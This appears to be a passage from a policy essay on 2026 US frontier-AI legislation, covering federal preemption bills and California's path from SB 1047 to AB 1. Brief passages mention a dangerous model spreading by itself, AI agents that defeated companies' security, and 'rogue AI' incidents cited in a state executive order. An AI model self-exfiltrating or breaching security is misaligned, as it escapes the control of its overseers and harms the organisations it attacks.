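Waiting for a better law is less attractive if governments are losing the ability to enforce one. That is the concern of Barnett, whose August 2026 paper lists fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining advanced AI even if they wanted to. They fall into four groups:

- **Hardware:** governments lose track of AI chips through smuggling or secret stockpiles, or because more countries learn to make them. Most of this would be difficult to reverse.
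- **Thresholds:** better methods bring dangerous training runs below the legal limit, or developers spread a run across many small sites that nobody monitors. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.
- **Dangerous models:** a developer builds a catastrophically dangerous model, someone releases or steals it, or it spreads by itself. All three would be almost impossible to reverse.
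- **Politics:** society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, or major powers refuse inspections. Some of this is reversible.

The third group gives the strongest reason to act early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors could find. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, and anyone could copy its weights, which might fill about a terabyte. Even if the developer deleted the model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. A rule that stops the training is therefore far easier to enforce than one that tries to contain the finished model.

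Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so they should act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. This argument applies equally well in any year, so by itself it cannot show that 2026 is the right time. It does support measures that impose little burden now and keep later choices open. Barnett's examples include tracking chips, mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, whistleblower protection and, as a further option, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

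That argument favors early laws with these measures and lends little support to a weak bill that has none of them. SB 53 has narrow versions of the reporting and whistleblower rules but does nothing to track chips. Barnett also expects companies' growing influence to make restraint harder over time. In 2026, however, a series of incidents made stronger proposals more politically acceptable, though that could change.

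### Why preemption makes ageing costlier

When a state law goes out of date, the legislature can amend it or another state can pass a better one. If a federal law preempts state laws, only Congress can update the rules, unless the law lets an agency revise them.

Congress usually acts more slowly than state legislatures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that many state legislatures pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, while changing federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, what safety frameworks must contain and which incidents developers must report.

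Suppose a federal law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes effect in March 2027 and bars state frontier laws for three years, and the threshold stays the same throughout. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then by March 2030 the law will cover only capabilities that would have taken at least 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. If it falls sixfold a year, the figure is about 2 × 10^28. California could otherwise change its own threshold in about 13 months, on AB 1's likely timetable, but the federal law would prevent it from doing so for those three years.

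There is still a serious case for preemption. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state tends to set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Under SB 27, for example, a California office could slow research that people in Ohio also want to benefit from. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER bill made a more practical argument. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), they wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Representative Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road".

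The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on what the laws require. A developer can usually meet both California's and New York's deadlines for incident reports by reporting within 72 hours. AEI finds that the three state laws all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and one well-written framework could probably satisfy all of them. But if ten states copied AB 1, a developer might have to admit ten teams of evaluators, each making its own requests and adding to the risk of leaked secrets. A single national team would be much cheaper and probably better.

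Uniformity matters more as the rules become more demanding. But most federal proposals to override state law have so far offered fairly light rules in return.

### From the moratorium to the December bills

The 2025 moratorium offered no safety rules. The House version would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how senators, worried that the plan broke Senate budget rules, rewrote it in June to make compliance a condition of federal broadband money. Opponents ranged from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.

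If the House version had become law, states could not have enforced SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois law until 2035. The attempt may even have helped its opponents. Transformer raised the possibility at the time that the sponsors would regret it, because new coalitions had formed to oppose it.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would have given developers federal duties on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. In return, it would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Brad Carson, ARI's president, replied that the draft turned a floor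 under state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

Bullock accepts much of both positions. He calls the draft the best federal framework so far, mainly because of the foothold argument. He argues that AI may require serious regulation within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority for most of that work, and it cannot build expertise in days or months, so it should start now. Even if the Commerce Department did little with its new powers at first, the "statutory bones" would be ready when officials wanted to use them.

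An episode in June 2026 shows what happens without such laws. Alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, the Trump administration used export controls to forbid the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock does not say whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials improvised it under powers Congress had never designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

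Federal rulemaking could also fix a weakness of California's SB 53. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, Commerce could have set a minimum quality for such documents.

Even so, Bullock thinks the draft would have done more harm than good as written, because it preempted state laws on AI "development", a term that covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment. He expects that courts would have considered a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state do. By the same logic, a state child-safety law for chatbots might have been preempted if companies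 could comply only by changing how they train their models.

The larger loss would have been the laws that states had not yet written. Bullock expects AI's risks to make stronger state laws politically possible between 2027 and 2029, a period when the draft would have blocked many such laws. California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 six months after the draft, which supports his prediction. Both bills regulate what developers do before release, so the draft would probably have overridden much of their content. The three-year limit on preemption would have helped, but Congress could have extended it, and Bullock fears that a 2026 framework could stay in place indefinitely.

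He would accept a "one-to-one" exchange, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only the state laws on the same subject. The July FRONTIER bill moved towards this by limiting its preemption to transparency, audits and incident reporting. But it let the new Under Secretary raise its compute thresholds and not lower them, and it barred the states from regulating those subjects below the thresholds. The bill also did not tie the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court had struck down the duties, the bar on state law might have survived.

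Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, was even more rigid. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Commerce could have blocked a model only by petitioning a federal court and showing a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. No other agency or official could have suspended one. Independent evaluators would have checked developers' models and reported imminent risks within 72 hours.

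Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could crowd out a stronger law. He thought the chance to pass strong legislation was wide open after the summer's incidents and that the bill could "slam it shut". Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also have overridden state frontier AI laws and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules, even though Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

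Hashim says the draft has better rules on company security than FRONTIER does, and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. These might have been a reasonable starting point in a bill that did not preempt state laws. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough", and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

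By December the main federal bills had dropped the trade. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft all leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition had asked for this approach, with a strong federal floor that states could add to. FRONTIER may have lost some Republican support because of the change. Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, has not formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

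| Proposal | State laws it would override | Who could strengthen an outdated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (2025) | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Congress, Commerce by regulation, and states after three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Congress; the Under Secretary in some respects, but not by lowering compute thresholds |
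| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; state powers to suspend models over catastrophic risk | Congress |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI (December 2026) | None that are stronger | Congress, the states and, to varying degrees, the new regulator |

### What followed the SB 1047 veto

California's record since 2024 is the best available test of the two predictions. Congress, which had no frontier law to build on, is a partial comparison.

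| Date | California | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and turns to outside experts | No frontier law |
| June and July 2025 | The experts report; Senator Wiener expands SB 53 | The Senate removes the moratorium |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | No frontier law |
| June and July 2026 | SB 53 in force | The Great American AI Act draft becomes the FRONTIER bill in seven weeks |
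| September 2026 | Newsom orders new safety plans | No AI bill from the summer has reached the House floor |
| December 2026 | Legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27 | Three stronger proposals, none passed |

The effort continued after the veto, although a strict reading of Salib's warning would suggest otherwise. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the experts' recommendations. SB 53 also revived the plan for a public computing platform, CalCompute, that CSET's *California’s Approach to AI Governance* lists among the contents of SB 1047. But California lost a year, and SB 53 did not include SB 1047's audits or duty of care. Supporters of SB 1047 could fairly say that its defeat produced a worse law, while someone who found that bill vague or burdensome might prefer SB 53.

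Events after SB 53 fit the foothold prediction better. Just over 14 months after Newsom signed it, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend and rename SB 53. Mowshowitz thinks AB 1 brings the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Legislators plainly did not consider the matter settled, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1.

The first law may have helped in several ways. Attorney General Bonta's office already monitors compliance with SB 53, and White reports that Bonta wants to build on existing state laws as his office uncovers further risks through enforcement. SB 53's failure to cover the attack on Hugging Face also gave legislators a specific defect to fix. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

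AB 1 came after SB 53, but the earlier law did not necessarily cause it, because the incidents of 2026 could explain the new bill on their own. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, supports both explanations. It traces SB 53 to the experts' report, but it also cites as background agents that defeated companies' security and apparent attempts to build bioweapons with AI. LAist likewise presents the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI. The state published its recommendations two months later, after what Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes as dozens of such incidents.

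The comparison with Congress also suggests that events drove much of the move toward stronger proposals. Congress had no frontier law to build on, yet its members moved from a moratorium to a proposal for limits on capability growth in about eighteen months. Trahan has said that Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to support the Great American AI Act. The comparison is imperfect, however, because federal drafters borrowed from California's SB 53, which may also have made stronger federal proposals seem more normal.

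The federal record also doesn't settle whether critics should have accepted the first offer. People who opposed the June draft because of its preemption now have three proposals they probably like better, so holding out did not lead to the worse bills Salib might have feared. But none of the three is law, and neither is AB 1. If Congress had passed the July FRONTIER bill that summer, federal law would have required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and California probably could not have enforced much of AB 1.

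Better evidence may come in 2027, if New York and Illinois strengthen their laws while states without such laws do nothing. Even then, the two states may have legislated early because they cared more about AI safety, and they might have passed strong laws in 2027 anyway.
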